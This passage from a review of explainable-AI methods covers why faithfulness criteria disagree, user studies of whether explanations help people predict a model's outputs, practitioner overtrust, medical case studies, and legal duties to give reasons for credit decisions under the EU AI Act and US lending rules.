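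Every output in the example is known exactly, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because an explanation doesn't specify what is being claimed. A list of two features might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to secure it. They therefore reject the search for one correct criterion and recommend choosing according to what the explanation is for. Some earlier researchers had concluded that such measures are too unreliable for real use. The example shows that disagreement alone doesn't prove this, although unfamiliar inputs can still distort any criterion that relies on deletion. Because the criteria disagree, a developer who picks one after seeing the scores can make a favoured explanation look best.

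A good score covers only the altered inputs that the criterion compares. Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant with high income but without high savings, and the explanation given is "high income". The sufficiency test keeps the income and sets savings to the baseline value of 0. The model still refuses, so the explanation gets a perfect score. A solver that checked every input with high income would find the applicant who also has high savings and gets the loan.

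## User studies and use in medicine, credit and law

An explanation can match a network's measured behaviour and still fail to help the person who reads it, so researchers also test explanations with people. In a task called forward simulation, participants see a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for other inputs. This task is close to what customers, doctors and auditors need to do, because they also want to know about cases beyond the one explained.

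### Predicting a model's next output

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 inputs with a neural network's predictions, then predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In a second test, they saw an input, the network's prediction for it and an altered copy of the input. They predicted the output for the copy before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that students could not do well just by giving the correct label.

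Without explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on a table of personal data used to predict income. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
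| Steps to a different prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data gave a clear improvement. Even that result is somewhat uncertain, because the study compared ten pairs of method and dataset. If no explanation helped at all, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still produce a result this strong about one time in eight. The margins of error were also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped by several points undetected.

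One of the failures involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network rated as positive. The altered copy replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the prediction became negative. The anchor was "bittersweet", which the copy no longer contained, so the rule did not apply. LIME gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04, against an intercept of 0.91, so a reader would expect the replacements to make no difference. Only 7 of 13 answers were right.

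The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy. Developers who choose an explanation method because users like it may therefore choose one that doesn't help those users.

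### Saliency maps and visible cues

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person worked on one of three tasks and saw one kind of map, or none. After every five training images, they predicted the network's output for seven new images without maps. This happened three times, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers:

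| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for huskies and wolves, as were the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The unrelated map, which marked visually striking areas without using the network, didn't help, so the improvements can't come merely from seeing a coloured overlay.

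The husky network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People can recognise snow in several maps and look for it in the next photograph. They infer the general rule "snow means wolf" by comparing many images, since no single map contains it. The improvement is good statistical evidence that maps help people learn such a rule for similar photographs.

The two foxes look much alike, and knowing that a network used the ears doesn't reveal what about the ears mattered. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show only where to look. Across the methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Scores from a standard deletion test did not predict which maps would help people.

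### Reading the answer off the attributions

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, can exaggerate the benefit of an explanation if people see the explanation while they answer. For example, SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, so anyone who knows the average can work out the prediction by addition, without knowing anything else about the model.

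A study with 335 people shows how large this effect can be. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, used three tables with five features each and explained the predictions with LIME or SHAP. Some participants trained with signed attributions and then answered questions both with and without them. Others never saw an explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Income (LIME) | Forest type (SHAP) | Wine quality (LIME) |
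|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions visible during the test | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| Attributions in training only | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| No attributions at any time | 68 | 58 | 61 |

On the forest data, people were nearly always right while they could see the attributions, but once these were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen any. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that the benefit of training with explanations generally lasted after the explanations were removed. For signed attributions, however, their significance tests don't support this on any of the three datasets. The income and wine scores do point that way, so a larger study might find a lasting benefit on those two datasets.

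The researchers had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud during the same kind of task. All those who saw signed attributions eventually added the bars for each class or roughly compared them. Students who saw only the size of the supporting attributions used several strategies, some of them wrong. One student looked only at which of two features had the longer bar and ignored their values. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspect that saliency maps without negative values, such as Grad-CAM's, may be harder to interpret for the same reason.

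Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which nobody could read off the answer. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves, each with an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random position. A heatmap marked the position but not whether there was a peak or a valley, so people still had to examine the curve. The researchers simulated the classifier, which let them control exactly how much of the highlighted area was correct:

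| Correct part of the highlighted area | Correct predictions (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

When 30% of the highlighted area was wrong, most of the benefit was gone. It is unclear whether an error of 15% matters, because the difference of about 7 points could be due to chance. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and 11 of those 23 could not describe the rule afterwards. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, a highlighted area shifted to one side, while real methods produce other kinds too.

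People's confidence fell much less than their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the average participant did little better than guessing.

### How practitioners read the output

Professionals who know the methods can also trust them too much. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists tend to misuse and over-rely on tools like SHAP. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey of data scientists with a similar result, where overtrust was greatest for widely used tools. The review adds that people who have spent a long time on a model are more likely to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Such a fit is weak evidence that the explanation is correct, as the plausible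 pictures from Guided Backprop showed.

When two methods disagree, practitioners have no standard procedure to follow. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) report in *XALIGN* that data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues often met conflicting explanations in their work but lacked a streamlined way to understand the differences. A data scientist who keeps the more familiar or convenient explanation ignores the possibility that the two methods measure different things.

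Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built an interface that shows where explanation methods conflict. For a random forest, it displays the results of LIME and two SHAP algorithms next to if-then rules taken from the trees. It also averages attributions over cases with similar feature values to show patterns across many predictions. Where the methods conflict, users can compare them with what they know about the subject, then change the data, the rules or the choice of method. But the display doesn't show whether a conflict is only sampling noise. Three specialists tried the interface and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explanation methods had difficulty relating the rules to the attributions. This is a small sample of opinions, and Hase and Bansal's results show that people can rate an explanation highly without getting better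 at predicting the model's behaviour.

### Two medical studies

The cancer-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise is *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021). It applied Shapley values to the eligibility criteria for a lung-cancer trial, rather than to the inputs of a neural network. Each set of criteria was assigned the hazard ratio among patients who met them, which compares the risk of death with and without the treatment. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues interpreted a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on this ratio.

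That interpretation holds only if the criterion's effects do not cancel out. Suppose there are two criteria, and adding the first lowers the ratio by 0.1 on its own but raises it by 0.1 when the second is already in force. The first criterion's Shapley value is zero, yet removing it from a trial that uses both would lower the ratio by 0.1. If a criterion's effect never changes sign, a value of exactly zero does mean it has no effect in any combination.

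A criterion whose Shapley value is only close to zero can still have a much larger effect when added to all the others. With ten criteria, that effect has a weight of one tenth in the Shapley value, so a value of 0.01 is compatible with an effect of 0.1, even if the criterion's effect never changes sign. Researchers can check this directly by recalculating the hazard ratio with every criterion except the one in question. They need enough patients to show that the difference is small rather than just uncertain, and the result applies to future trials only if their patients are similar.

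*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used saliency maps to examine networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as text markers near the edge of the image. This suggested that the networks might recognise where an X-ray came from instead of signs of disease.

The researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by running the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where accuracy fell, and by altering images to see how the output changed. When a map is used only to suggest a hypothesis, a misleading map does limited harm, because later tests can refute the hypothesis. It would be unsafe to conclude from a map that a network ignores text markers, because the network may rely on one that the map doesn't highlight.

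### Legal duties to give reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe a method such as SHAP, and Günther and colleagues note that scholars still debate how to interpret such laws.

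Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the new dates alone don't determine when people can first rely on it.

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. For scoring systems that add up points for each factor, the official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted two ways of finding the reasons. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or just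 above the pass mark.

The two methods can give different main reasons, as this invented example shows:

| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 55 | 30 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 50 | 35 |

The largest shortfall is in income (15 points) when the comparison is with all applicants, but in credit history (also 15 points) when it is with those who just passed. For a model that adds up points, each shortfall is an exact interventional SHAP value with its sign reversed, using the comparison group as the background data. The problem of choosing a baseline therefore existed in lending before neural networks.

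In a points system, 15 more points for income raise any applicant's total by 15, whatever their credit history, so the calculation for one applicant also supports conclusions about others. A neural network has no fixed points per factor, and SHAP's average can combine cases where income matters a lot with cases where it doesn't matter at all. SHAP's top three features can also change between runs, so a lender that took its principal reasons from them could send the same applicant two letters with different reasons.

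### Can local explanations meet these duties?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their purpose when the parties have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan wants its decision to stand, while the applicant may want to contest it. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and the background data, so it can pick an explanation that suits its interests.

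A bank can change the explanations without changing any decision about its past customers. None of the four past customers in the SHAP section had high income without high savings. With the original loan model, the approved applicant's interventional attributions are 0.375 for income and 0.125 for savings. If the bank changes only the output for "high income, no high savings" from refusal to approval, every past customer still gets the same decision, but the attributions become 0.5 and 0. The bank could then truthfully report that SHAP attributes nothing to savings. Günther and colleagues mention research on deliberate manipulation of this kind, including work that develops a model and its harmless explanations together.

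Günther and colleagues object to local explanations even when the developer is honest, because by their measure of informativeness such explanations reveal nothing substantial about a complex model. They "find it hard to imagine" that these explanations would be appropriate under the AI Act. They leave open whether local explanations could become suitable if they included information about a region of inputs, or whether regulators and auditors will have to abandon them.

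This standard is arguably stricter than Article 86. Someone who asks about the main elements of one decision doesn't necessarily want to know how the model treats everybody else. If the model adds up one term per feature, SHAP can calculate exactly how much each feature changed the result relative to a stated comparison group, and a court could reasonably accept that as an explanation. But a person who wants to challenge a decision usually needs to know whether the bank applied the same criteria to others, and an attribution for one case can't show that.

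Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race. Both get the loan, but the explanations give more weight to debt for one and to income for the other. Checking only the decisions would miss this difference. They also argue that post hoc methods inherently cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, because someone can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look fair.

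An auditor who can query the model can still compare pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, as in the earlier postcode test. This comparison doesn't detect discrimination through other features that stand in for race.

In credit, attributions are most useful in practice for suggesting reasons that the lender then checks. If SHAP ranks savings first for a refused applicant, the lender can query the model with higher savings and everything else unchanged. If the decision changes to approval, the refusal letter can report that result, and an auditor with access to the same model can reproduce it without choosing a baseline. If the decision doesn't change, savings may still have lowered the score, but an applicant who took a letter citing savings as advice would save more and be refused again.
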